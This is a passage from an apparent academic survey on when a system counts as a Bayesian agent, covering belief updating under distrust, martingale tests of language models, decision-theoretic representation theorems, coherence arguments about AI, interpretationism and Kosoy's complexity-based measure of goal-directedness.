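If the experimenter also tells subjects how likely each signal is under each hypothesis, and they believe it, Bayes' rule fixes the posterior exactly. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) studies what happens when subjects don't fully believe what they are told. In its example, someone receives a message asking for money. A relative sends such a message with probability 2/3 if in need and 1/3 if not. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. The ratio is two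 to one in both cases, so a recipient who starts with even odds and trusts the sender should conclude that there is a 2/3 chance the need is real, whoever sent the message.

Most people would suspect that the acquaintance's message is a scam. If the recipient thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance that the sender is a scammer who always asks for money, the probability of real need is still about 0.66 for the relative but only about 0.50 for the acquaintance. An experimenter who assumed that the recipient trusted the messages completely would conclude that the recipient had broken Bayes' rule. Noor and Yang prove that an agent who reacts in this way to how rare a signal is, but satisfies all their other conditions for Bayesian updating, is updating correctly on a mixture of the announced probabilities and its own suspicions. They cite an experiment by Hu in which 95 per cent of subjects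 behaved as if they did not completely trust the information they received.

Noor and Yang argue that it isn't enough for some view of the signals to make an agent Bayesian, because that test leaves the analyst too free to explain away failures. They also require a plausible reason for the agent to hold that view, such as distrust of the source. A separate condition excludes any agent that never changes its beliefs. This rules out the rock, which could otherwise pass as an agent that trusts nothing.

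Another test is possible when the observer can also see the events being forecast. Consider an agent that believes each day's weather is independent of the rest, with a fixed but unknown chance of rain. *Forecasts and Conditionally I.I.D. Models* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2026) shows that its forecasts over two days must meet two conditions: rain followed by a dry day must be as probable as a dry day followed by rain, and each outcome must make itself more likely the next day. Any forecasts that meet both conditions are consistent with such a belief. For the newcomer, both orders have a probability of 0.16, and rain raises the chance of more rain from 0.38 to 0.58. A gambler who thinks that rain makes a dry day "due" would fail the second condition. But two days of forecasts aren't enough to tell whether the agent instead believes that wet weather tends to persist from one day to the next.

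### Updating beliefs that the observer has attributed

An observer who sees only a system's actions can still require that the beliefs attributed to it change over time as Bayes' rule prescribes. Zambrano's stubborn umbrella carrier already met this requirement.

McGregor and colleagues prove that for agents without limits on memory or computation, the demand for Bayesian updating excludes nothing. In their framework, the agent tries to maximise its chance of succeeding at least once. If a policy is optimal for some attributed environment, then after any possible sequence of actions and inputs, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment. Otherwise, switching to a better continuation at that point would have improved the original policy, which was already optimal. The observer can therefore start from a single attribution and update it forever.

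Like ordinary Bayesian updating, this update takes account of the actions and inputs so far. The only difference is that it also assumes the agent has not yet succeeded, even if it has. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering because the goal affects how the belief changes.

Their example has two environments that look the same to the agent. On the first turn, the agent succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters environment X; otherwise it enters environment Y without having succeeded. It then needs action A to succeed again in X, or action B to succeed at all in Y. Ordinary updating assigns X a probability of 0.9, so an agent that cared only about future success would choose A. But in X the agent has already achieved its goal, so a second success is worth nothing. Action B guarantees at least one success, whereas action A leaves the probability of at least one success at 0.9.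 The optimal agent therefore chooses B, as if it were certain of being in Y, and value-laden filtering produces that certainty.

The observer can also keep ordinary Bayesian updating by changing the attribution so that success can occur only once. The agent then assigns X a probability of 0.9 but ignores it, because nothing it does in X can make a difference. The same agent can therefore be described, at the same moment, as nearly sure that it is in X or as certain that it is not, and its actions fit both descriptions equally well. Such an attribution can be impossible to find only when memory is limited, as with the absent-minded driver on the motorway.

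Requiring Bayesian updating therefore adds almost nothing to a purely behavioural definition. Since every policy is optimal for some environment, the observer can always, with this one adjustment, assign the rock beliefs that follow Bayes' rule. For the rule to exclude more, the observer must be able to identify the agent's beliefs independently of the actions they are meant to explain, and must know something about the evidence. An observer who knows which signals are possible can rule out a belief that rises whichever signal arrives. To work out what the agent's next belief should be, the observer must also know how likely the agent thinks each signal is.

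### Martingale tests of language models

Language models are unusual in that an observer can sample their expectations. A language model gives a probability to each possible continuation of a text, so it can generate its own future evidence, and researchers can then check whether its forecasts stay the same on average. They have used this check to study in-context learning, in which a model learns a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Several earlier papers had proposed that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference.

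Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a model to fill in the rest, one patient at a time. The invented results contain no new information about the drug, so on average they shouldn't change the forecast for any remaining patient. If they do change it on average, the forecast for a given patient may depend on the irrelevant matter of whether the model fills in that patient first or last.

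Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three artificial tasks in which they knew how the data arose. The martingale property held over short continuations, but the forecasts drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data the way Bayesian learning predicts. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

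Later work found that the drift can be temporary. *Position* (2025) examines prior-fitted networks, which learn to make Bayesian predictions by training on data sampled from a chosen prior. On average, their forecasts become slightly too confident over the first few steps and then settle. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilised. Starting the sequence with five answers the model had given independently removed most of the drift, as did further training, without making the model less accurate. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

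A model can also fail the test and still predict well. *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) reports that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, violate the martingale property yet perform optimally by the standards of information theory. The failure therefore counts more against a model under a strict definition of a Bayesian agent than under one that tolerates errors.

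Other researchers have extended the idea to reasoning and to action. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures how well a model's initial belief predicts the direction in which that belief later moves. A Bayesian agent's initial belief should not predict this at all. The paper cites Molavi for the claim that this martingale property defines Bayesian rationality, but Molavi shows that observed beliefs must have the property only if the agent has correct expectations about its signals. A model with incorrect expectations could score badly even if it applied Bayes' rule perfectly.

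*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) applies the test to transformers that choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. A posterior sampler chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. That probability is a belief, so it should stay the same on average while the transformer generates its own future choices and rewards. A program that always chose between two options by tossing a fair coin would also pass, because its probabilities never change.

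## What preferences reveal about beliefs and utilities

Any test of Bayesian updating needs a way to learn what an agent believes. In the 1920s and 1930s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti developed the classical method, which is to offer the agent bets and see which it accepts. Later theorists extended the method from single bets to whole sets of preferences. They proved that orderly enough preferences determine the agent's utilities and, in some versions of the result, its probabilities.

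### Measuring belief by betting

De Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as a price. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains tomorrow. A person's probability of rain is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket, so a price of 58p means a probability of 0.58. Some combinations of prices guarantee a loss. Someone who pays 60p for a ticket on rain and 60p for a ticket on a dry day has spent £1.20 on a pair that is certain to pay £1. De Finetti proved that a person is safe from sure losses of this kind if and only if their prices obey the laws of probability.

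This definition is operational, but it treats every pound as equally valuable, which is wrong for someone who needs exactly £1 for the bus home. Ramsey avoided the problem by measuring utilities first. He looked for a proposition that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin landed heads. If the person prefers A to B but doesn't mind whether they get A on heads and B on tails or the other way round, they must believe in heads to degree 1/2. Ramsey could then use such gambles to build a scale of utility, because an outcome lies halfway between A and B if the person likes it exactly as much as the gamble.

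A degree of belief is then a ratio of differences on that scale. If the person is indifferent between having X for certain and having Y if it rains and Z if it doesn't, then

$$p(\text{rain})=\frac{u(X)-u(Z)}{u(Y)-u(Z)}.$$

For the newcomer, going out without the umbrella means a soaking (utility 0) if it rains and a dry walk (utility 10) if it doesn't. If they are indifferent between that and a sure outcome with a utility of 4.2, their probability of rain is (4.2 − 10)/(0 − 10), or 0.58.

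*Ramsey's Representation Theorem* distinguishes measuring degrees of belief and desire from justifying claims about what rational degrees of belief and desire are like, and notes that decision theorists have seldom separated the two problems. A definition of agency needs a way to measure beliefs and desires, but Ramsey's formula assumes that people choose by expected utility, so it measures belief only in people who do.

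### What the representation theorems prove

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities as given and derived only the utilities. Their agent ranks lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with stated chances. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) sets out a standard version of the result with four axioms. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. Continuity requires that if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse. Independence requires that if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same chances.

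An agent whose preferences satisfy these axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility. An observer can set the utility of a soaking at 0 and that of a dry walk at 10, then find the lottery between them that the newcomer likes as much as a walk with the umbrella. If that lottery gives a 50 per cent chance of each, the umbrella walk has a utility of 5. The choice of 0 and 10 is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

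Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem doesn't need stated chances. His agent ranks acts, and an act assigns a consequence to every state of the world. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry must think rain is more likely. To turn such comparisons into exact numbers, Savage assumed infinitely many states, so that one can divide the world into events as improbable as one likes. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding theorem, the agent ranks propositions, and an act such as taking an umbrella is a proposition that the agent can make true.

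| Theorem | What the agent ranks | What the observer takes as given | What the preferences determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Lotteries | The chances in each lottery | Utilities, apart from the zero point and the unit |
| Savage | Acts | The states and consequences, with the same utility for a consequence in every state | One probability function, and utilities apart from the zero point and the unit |
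| Jeffrey and Bolker | Propositions | The propositions | A family of matching probabilities and utilities, with a single probability function only if utility has no upper or lower limit |

These theorems exclude some agents because preferences can conflict. A policy specifies only what the system does in each situation, whereas a set of preferences compares every option with every other. Someone who prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot can't be maximising any utility function over the three, because the apple's utility would have to be higher than itself.

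But the ranking has to be very large, and it includes options that nobody could offer. The newcomer faces two states, rain and no rain, and three consequences, which are a dry walk without the umbrella, a soaking, and a walk with the umbrella. That makes nine acts and 36 pairs to compare. The newcomer's actual decision concerns only one pair, and 30 of the others involve an act that would bring a soaking on a dry day or a dry walk without an umbrella in the rain. With ten states and five consequences, there are almost ten million acts.

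### Where the preferences come from

An experimenter can describe these options to a person and ask which they would choose. A rock can't answer, so an observer must assign it preferences, and complete indifference fits its behavior as well as a preference for staying still. Complete indifference satisfies all four axioms in Bales's list, since continuity and independence apply only when the agent prefers one thing to another. Savage's axioms exclude an indifferent rock, because they require the agent to prefer at least one thing to another, but they don't necessarily exclude a rock that prefers to stay still.

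The thermostat has only two options, heating on and heating off, which are too few to form a preference cycle. A chess program has more options and may score thousands of positions before it moves, but unless somebody extends it, it has no disposition to choose between a soaking and a dry walk, or between a certain draw and a lottery over wins and losses. A lookup table that gave the planner's answers to every such question would satisfy the axioms if and only if the planner did.

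An observer can't infer a preference from a choice alone. If someone takes the left of two closed boxes, they may want what is in it, or they may be mistaken about what is in it. McGregor and colleagues don't assume that a theorist knows a system's preferences, and their reason is similar to one given by the philosopher Daniel Hausman. An observer needs to know the agent's beliefs to infer its preferences from its choices, but can't infer the beliefs without knowing how the agent values the outcomes. Experimenters avoid this problem by telling people what each box contains and assuming that they understand and believe it, which already treats them as having beliefs.

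The uniqueness results depend on this extra knowledge. McGregor and colleagues note that the representations in the classical theorems differ only by fairly simple transformations, whereas the attributions that fit a policy alone can be very different in character.

### The same choices with different probabilities

If an observer could obtain a complete and consistent set of preferences, Savage's theorem would yield a single probability function, provided that each consequence has the same utility in every state. Without that assumption, the preferences do not determine a single probability function, a problem that Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane analysed in 1990.

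Take an agent that gives rain and dry weather a probability of 1/2 each. Now change the probabilities to 1/3 for rain and 2/3 for dry weather, and double the utility of everything that happens in the rain. For an act that leads to $x$ in the rain and $y$ in dry weather, the new expected utility is

$$\tfrac13\cdot 2u(x)+\tfrac23\,u(y)=\tfrac43\left[\tfrac12\,u(x)+\tfrac12\,u(y)\right].$$

Every act is worth 4/3 of what it was before, so their order doesn't change. The umbrellas from the earlier examples show the same thing:

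| Option | Original utility in rain | Original utility in dry weather | Expected utility with 1/2 and 1/2 | Expected utility with 1/3 and 2/3, rain utilities doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6.67 |
| Leaky umbrella | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 4.67 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 10 | 5 | 6.67 |

An agent that thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely makes the same choices as one that thinks rain is half as likely as dry weather but cares twice as much about what happens when it rains. Savage's axioms don't rule out the second agent, because they require only that the ranking of consequences be the same in every state, and doubling the utilities when it rains doesn't change the ranking.

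*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* proves the general case. Let $p$ be the agent's probability function under Savage's theorem, and let $c$ be any other that gives every state a positive probability if $p$ does. The utility of a consequence $x$ in state $s$ can then be

$$v(x,s)=\frac{p(s)}{c(s)}\,u(x),$$

so that $c(s)\,v(x,s)=p(s)\,u(x)$ and the two functions yield the same expected utilities. They may even disagree about which of two events is more likely.

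Watching the agent learn doesn't show which description is correct either. Suppose it sees a dark cloud, which under both descriptions is twice as likely before rain as before dry weather. Bayes' rule changes the probabilities of rain and dry weather from (1/2, 1/2) to (2/3, 1/3) in the first description, and from (1/3, 2/3) to (1/2, 1/2) in the second. The second description still doubles the rain utilities, so it ranks every act as the first does. To choose between them, the observer needs an independent reason to think that the agent values a dry coat equally in all weathers, or a restriction on which beliefs count as reasonable, as David Lewis proposed.

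### Beliefs that are not probabilities

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, questions whether the numbers have to be probabilities. His example replaces each probability $p$ with a degree of belief $b=9p+1$, which runs from 1 for an impossibility to 10 for a certainty. These numbers break the laws of probability. If the newcomer gives rain a probability of 0.58, the degrees of belief are 6.22 for rain and 4.78 for dry weather, which add up to 11 instead of 1.

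An agent with such beliefs needs a different rule for choosing. For each possible outcome, it multiplies the utility by the degree of belief, then subtracts the utility. Since $bu-u=9pu$, these values add up to nine times the act's expected utility. Leaving the umbrella at home scores 4.78 × 10 − 10, or 37.8, and taking it scores 45, so the newcomer takes it, as before. Zynda concludes that an agent that can be represented as having probabilities doesn't necessarily have them. To conclude that it does, we would have to treat degrees of belief as a useful fiction, or as purely comparative, or find some further reason, such as simplicity, to regard the probabilistic description as the true one.

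One reply is that the two sets of numbers are only different notations. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends this reply against Hájek's objection that a function which breaks the axioms of probability is by definition not a probability function. The objection is right about the function, but a degree of belief is a state of mind, which can have more than one accurate numerical description, just as a temperature can. On this view, Zynda's numbers describe the same beliefs as the probabilities do. The state-dependent description describes different beliefs, because someone who expects rain and someone who merely dreads it are in different states of mind. This seems right, and it makes state-dependent utility the more serious problem for an observer who wants to know what an agent believes.

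Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, think the comparative view is too weak. If a person's beliefs had only an order of likelihood, it would make no sense to say that the person thinks one thing much more likely than another, or is more confident of something than somebody else is. Yet such differences seem to explain behaviour. If most people could stake a prize on either 2 + 2 = 4 or George W. Bush being an alien, they would choose 2 + 2 = 4 immediately, but they would need longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one.

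Their main objection is the more general one that an agent can be represented as having beliefs and desires it doesn't have. A cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank teller, but it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes suffers a blow to the head that gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to endanger Irene Adler and believes that a certain plan would do it, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. A representation theorem assigns him his old beliefs and desires, which he no longer has.

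Such a Holmes is impossible if beliefs and desires are simply whatever the theorem assigns. Meacham and Weisberg object that this definition changes the subject, since it abandons the beliefs and desires that ordinary explanations refer to. It also makes mistakes impossible, because anyone who has beliefs and utilities in this sense automatically maximises expected utility, and anyone whose preferences break the axioms has neither. If we ask only that a system act as if it were maximising expected utility, the theorem adds little, because the axioms already determine which preferences qualify.

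Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek also challenge the link between belief and preference, using the example of a Zen monk who has opinions about what will happen but is indifferent to all of it. He has the same preferences as the completely indifferent rock, so a definition that relies on preferences alone can't distinguish between them. They propose treating degree of belief as a basic concept that we shouldn't try to define in terms of something else.

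### Whether incoherent agents can be exploited

Coherence arguments say that a system would have preferences that satisfy the axioms because an agent with other preferences can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas and apples to carrots. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the same apple, three pence poorer. Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky used this kind of reasoning to predict how advanced AI systems would behave. Bales reconstructs the argument with three premises and rejects all of them.

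The first premise is that an agent that violates any of the four axioms will accept some series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. Bales finds no argument that this is true of continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some terrible outcome, and the same to avoid a 1 per cent risk or any smaller one. This may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so it isn't certain to end up worse off. Defenders of the argument can drop continuity and use a weaker model of the agent, or keep it as a simplifying assumption, an option Bales thinks is worth taking seriously.

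Elliott Thornley disputes the premise for completeness as well. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B but doesn't regard them as equally good either. It might swap A for B, then swap B for a slightly worse version of A, and so end up worse off. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up A, it refuses the second swap, and its preferences remain incomplete. Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness still succeeds if the aim is only to model behaviour. An observer who saw only these two decisions could describe the agent as liking B best, but that description would no longer fit if the same agent started with B in another trial and accepted the worse version of A.

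The second premise is that highly capable AI systems won't be exploitable, because their developers and the market will favour systems that act competently. Bales doubts that this pressure is strong enough to ensure it. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even though each member's preferences may be consistent. An exploitable preference does no harm unless somebody knows about it, wants to take advantage of it and can offer the right trades. Someone who wants to cheat an agent can also lie to it, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect the agent from that.

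Satisfying the axioms by exact maximisation can also require an impractical amount of computation, and the effort might be better spent on, for example, learning about the stock market. Bales therefore expects competition to push systems towards expected utility maximisation mainly in situations they often face or where exploitation is a real danger. Immunity from exploitation is in any case poor evidence of agency, since a rock is also immune.

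The third premise is that knowing a system acts as an expected utility maximiser helps us predict its behaviour. Bales objects, as Shah did, that any behaviour fits some utility function. If a carrot at two o'clock and a carrot at three o'clock are different outcomes, even the agent that traded its way back to an apple has broken no axiom. In the argument's defence, Bales suggests that this knowledge could still be informative if we had good grounds for restricting the utility functions, such as evidence from current AI systems or a presumption that their goals are fairly simple. But those grounds would have to come from outside the argument.

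### A test with controlled options

Expected utility theory can fail when an experimenter decides the options and what they pay. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019) gave people 100 tokens to divide between two accounts, each paying out if a particular event occurred. The exchange rate from tokens to money varied from round to round. The events depended on a draw from an urn or on simulated stock prices, and the subjects received no information about the probabilities. The subjects were students in a laboratory and members of a large panel of the American population.

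The design also tested whether beliefs stayed consistent across questions. In some rounds the first account paid out only in the first of three possible states, and in others it paid out in the first or the second. If the rates are the same, a person who maximises expected utility should put more tokens into that account when it covers two states.

Most subjects chose consistently enough to be maximising some utility function over the amounts in the two accounts, but the vast majority were not maximising expected utility under any fixed probabilities. Subjects tended to buy less of a payoff when its price rose, as expected utility theory predicts, but not by enough to satisfy the theory. A more permissive theory, in which people hold several probability functions and prepare for the worst of them, explained the choices of only one more subject. Both groups showed the same pattern, and subjects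 with lower cognitive ability scores did not show larger violations.

The test assumes that people are not risk-seeking and that a dollar is worth the same to them whichever event occurs. The second assumption is reasonable for money won by betting on an urn, but an observer of an unfamiliar system couldn't take it for granted. Under these assumptions, the theory rules out a great deal, including most of the people in the experiment. These people are clearly planners with limited computation, which a definition of a Bayesian agent ought to include.

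Even if we require only that preferences come close to satisfying the axioms, people may not qualify. Echenique and colleagues measured how far each subject's choices were from expected utility and found that small mistakes could not account for the violations. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the claim that people approximately satisfy the axioms is trivially true if "approximately" is defined loosely enough. They think the claim is interesting only if no equally simple theory describes people better, and they argue that several do, including later versions of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, which was designed to fit the mistakes people actually make.

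## Restricting the agent to reasonable or simple beliefs and goals

Few people would believe that the trivial attributions described so far capture a real mind. An agent that still expects rain after a hundred dry days is unreasonable, and a goal that lists every move the system will ever make is very long. An observer could therefore keep the usual definition of a Bayesian agent but allow only reasonable beliefs and goals, or only simple ones. Philosophers have mostly worked on reasonableness, and computer scientists on simplicity.

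### How coherence permits absurd beliefs

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis asked how the facts about a person's evidence and choices determine what that person believes and wants. Interpretationists answer that people have whichever beliefs and desires best rationalise their choices given their evidence. Williams explains in *Representational Scepticism* (2016) that this answer faces a problem if very different interpretations rationalise the same choices equally well. Lewis sketched an argument that they do, even if we require an interpretation to be coherent, with probabilities that follow Bayes' rule and choices that maximise expected utility. Williams develops the sketch into a proof and calls the problem the bubble puzzle.

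In his example, Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw and hits the near end, so that the money flies up and he can catch it. The obvious explanation is that he thinks he lives in an ordinary world and wants to be rich in it. But he would also hit the seesaw if he were almost certain that things behave in the usual way only within a few hundred miles of him, and he wanted to be rich in that strange world and didn't care what happened to him in an ordinary one.

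The proof sorts possible worlds into cells. Two worlds belong to the same cell if nothing Karl could ever perceive or do would distinguish them, so an ordinary world shares a cell with a twin that differs from it only outside his bubble. The value of an action $A$ is an average over the cells $c$:

$$v(A)=\sum_{c}p(c\mid A)\,v(c).$$

Here $v(c)$ is the average utility of the worlds in the cell, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the ordinary world in which Karl catches the money has probability 0.48 and utility 10, while its twin has probability 0.02 and utility 0. The cell then has probability 0.5 and value 9.6. If the two worlds swap probabilities and utilities, the cell's probability and value stay the same, and so do Karl's choices. New evidence can't distinguish the two assignments either, because it either rules out a whole cell or leaves the proportions within it unchanged.

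This version of the proof relies on evidential decision theory, which values an action by how well things are likely to go, given that the person does it. Lewis preferred causal decision theory, which gives a separate weight to each background condition that the action can't affect, such as whether the laws of nature hold everywhere. Swapping one pair of worlds changes those weights and can change the value of an action. Williams shows that the puzzle returns if all the ordinary worlds and all the bubble worlds are swapped at once.

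Karl is a rational agent under both interpretations, so the puzzle isn't directly about what counts as an agent. But it shows that learning what a system perceives isn't enough to exclude absurd attributions, a question the earlier results left open. The observer knows all of Karl's evidence and everything he would choose, and the absurd beliefs still fit.

### Requiring good reasons

Lewis's own remedy, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and other papers, was to treat some contents as more eligible than others. Roughly, a belief is a better candidate if it is about natural properties, which have short definitions in terms of basic physics. Williams points out that this ranking is much easier to apply to words than to thoughts, unless thoughts are also made of word-like parts.

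Williams's remedy is to require substantive rationality as well as consistency. An agent is substantively rational when its beliefs and desires respond to good reasons. Pautz, in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, illustrates the idea with Sally, who dodges a rock that an enemy throws at her. A perverse interpretation is that she wants the rock to hit her, thinks it is flying away, and believes that stepping aside will magically bring it back. But what Sally sees gives her reason to believe the rock is coming, and she has reason to want to avoid pain. The correct interpretation is the one that makes her most rational overall, even if it includes some irrational beliefs.

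This requirement excludes many trivial attributions. Zambrano's umbrella carrier has seen nothing that gives them reason to expect rain on exactly the days when they will carry the umbrella. An agent with a dogmatic prior has no reason to think that any change of habit leads to hell.

However, an observer must know which beliefs and desires are reasonable to apply the requirement. Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, treats facts about justification as basic and doesn't try to derive them. He can draw on existing theories of when human beliefs and actions are justified. But he writes that we would need an account of alien psychology and rationality to interpret an alien, and we don't have one. The requirement is therefore hardest to apply to the unfamiliar objects for which we most need a test.

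Requiring the most reasonable interpretation could also exclude agents with strange goals. A robot might stack stones all day and rebuild any stack that falls. The simplest explanation is that it wants stacks of stones. An observer looking for the most reasonable interpretation might instead decide that the robot wants something sensible, such as a wall, and is mistaken about how to build one. Because the requirement is comparative, the observer could still accept the strange goal if the robot ignored every opportunity to build a wall. But the observer would need a way to weigh a strange desire against a false belief, which Williams's theory doesn't supply.

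Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, doubts that substantive rationality helps determine what an agent believes. We can easily imagine an agent with no morals, and almost as easily one that never learns from experience, because its behaviour would still follow a clear pattern. An agent that rejects the simplest deductions or never takes the steps needed to reach its goals is much harder to imagine. Chalmers takes this as evidence that deduction and means-end reasoning matter far more to our idea of an agent than learning or morality do.

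He also thinks that the bubble puzzle has a simpler solution. Williams already assumes that perception represents the world. If Karl can see that two things are one metre apart, and can use the same concept in thought, then he can think about something 200 metres away even if he can see only 100 metres. His thoughts about distant places are then about ordinary distances, and the observer doesn't have to judge whether they are reasonable. This would help with strange goals, but it requires the observer to know how the system's perceptions connect to its thoughts. Siantonas (2023) instead proposes that the correct interpretation is the one under which the agent is best disposed to know things. The observer would then have to judge what counts as knowledge rather than what is reasonable.

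### Why short descriptions are not enough

Simplicity seems easier to define than reasonableness. An object's description complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has tried to define goal-directed behaviour in these terms.

Optimality alone excludes nothing, so the definition also has to restrict which beliefs and goals it accepts. It could accept only those that are much shorter to describe than the policy, since they would explain the policy well. This comparison is better than a fixed limit on length, because a change of programming language can add a constant number of bits to every description.

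If we count only the length of descriptions, no computable attribution can meet this standard. A program can contain a utility function $U$, a prior $\zeta$ and a general instruction to find the best policy for them. If $c$ is the length of that instruction, an optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$K(\pi)\le K(U)+K(\zeta)+c.$$

The policy is therefore never much more complex than the beliefs and goals that explain it. For example, a short program containing the rules of chess and an instruction to search every possible game to the end would play perfectly, though no computer could finish the search.

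Chess is difficult because of the computation it requires, so Kosoy's measure, $C$, counts computation as well as description length. It treats a system as a circuit that is produced by a program and processes one input at a time. $C$ includes the length of the program, the time and memory the circuit needs to run, and the time and memory the program needs to produce it. In a machine that learns, producing the circuit corresponds to training. The two times enter as logarithms, so doubling either one adds a fixed number of bits. The theorist chooses the weight of each resource and can set some of the weights to zero.

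### Kosoy's measure

Kosoy says that a policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$, for some $g>0$, if there are a prior $\zeta$ and a utility function $U$ such that every policy $\pi'$ satisfies the following condition:

$$\text{if}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi'}[U]\ge\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi}[U],\quad\text{then}\quad C(\pi')\ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)+C(U)+g.$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi}[U]$ is the expected utility of following $\pi$ under the prior $\zeta$. The reference prior $\zeta_0$ covers every world model the theorist allows and gives more weight to simpler ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)$ is a penalty, in bits, for attributing a prior that differs from $\zeta_0$. In words, a goal explains a policy well if achieving it to the same degree takes many more bits than stating the goal and the beliefs.

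Suppose a lock displays a code and opens if the system enters the right key, which is equally likely to be any of $2^{20}$ (about a million) keys. A known formula converts each key into its code, but there is no shortcut from a code back to its key, so the system has to run the formula on one key after another until the result matches. It then enters a single key.

Suppose that the formula takes 100 bits to describe and about a thousand ($2^{10}$) steps to run, and that each doubling of the running time adds one bit to complexity. The utility function checks only one key, so its complexity is 100 + 10 = 110 bits. Suppose also that the penalty for the prior is 5 bits. A policy that tries every key needs the formula, another 10 bits of instructions and $2^{30}$ steps, so its complexity is 100 + 10 + 30 = 140 bits. If no policy of lower complexity opens the lock as reliably, this policy's score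 is 140 − 110 − 5 = 25.

| Policy | How often it opens the lock | Cost in bits | Score for the goal of opening the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every key | Always | 140 | 25 |
| Tries half the keys | Half the time | 139 | 24 |
| Tries about a thousand keys | One time in a thousand | 130 | 15 |
| Always enters the same key | One time in a million | 10 | At most −105 |

The scores in the first three rows assume that no policy with a shorter description does as well. Mistakes lower the score only slightly, since a system that fails half the time loses only one bit. The measure also rules out the simplest trivial goals. For example, a system might answer each code with a key that somebody picked at random. An observer could suppose that its goal is to give exactly these answers, but that goal would take about as many bits to describe as the policy does, so the score would be close to zero.

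Kosoy notes that if we fix the beliefs and the goal, $g$ is essentially Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power, applied to policies. That measure depends on how few possible outcomes are at least as good as the one the system achieved.

The penalty on beliefs is less effective than the penalty on goals. To calculate it, we write both priors as weightings of the same list of world models, $w_0(\nu)$ for the reference prior and $w(\nu)$ for the attributed one. The penalty is the smallest value, over all such lists, of

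$$\sum_{\nu}w_0(\nu)\log_2\frac{w_0(\nu)}{w(\nu)}.$$

Suppose the observer attributes a version of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, which puts weight 1/101 on the reference prior and 100/101 on a world that punishes every departure from a chosen policy. The list needs only two entries, and the penalty is at most $\log_2 101$, or about 6.7 bits, however complicated the policy is. A table of a thousand random actions takes about a thousand bits to describe, and there may be no much shorter policy that does as well under this prior. The table could therefore score hundreds of bits.

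Kosoy intended the penalty to exclude dogmatic priors, and she expected that a randomly chosen policy would almost never score highly. Reversing the order of the two priors in the formula would handle this case. The penalty would then depend on how improbable the punishing world is under the reference prior, and would be roughly as large as the policy's description.

Kosoy first thought that the definition had to account for the amount of computation. She later gave a corrected version that uses description complexity alone, with the Solomonoff prior as $\zeta_0$. This prior is a weighted average of all computable hypotheses, and no computer can calculate it exactly. The earlier argument against description complexity assumed that a program could contain the prior, which is impossible here. In this version, no computable policy can match a perfectly goal-directed one, so no machine could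 be perfectly goal-directed. The version that accounts for computation is more useful for real systems.

### Separating what a system wants from how it plans

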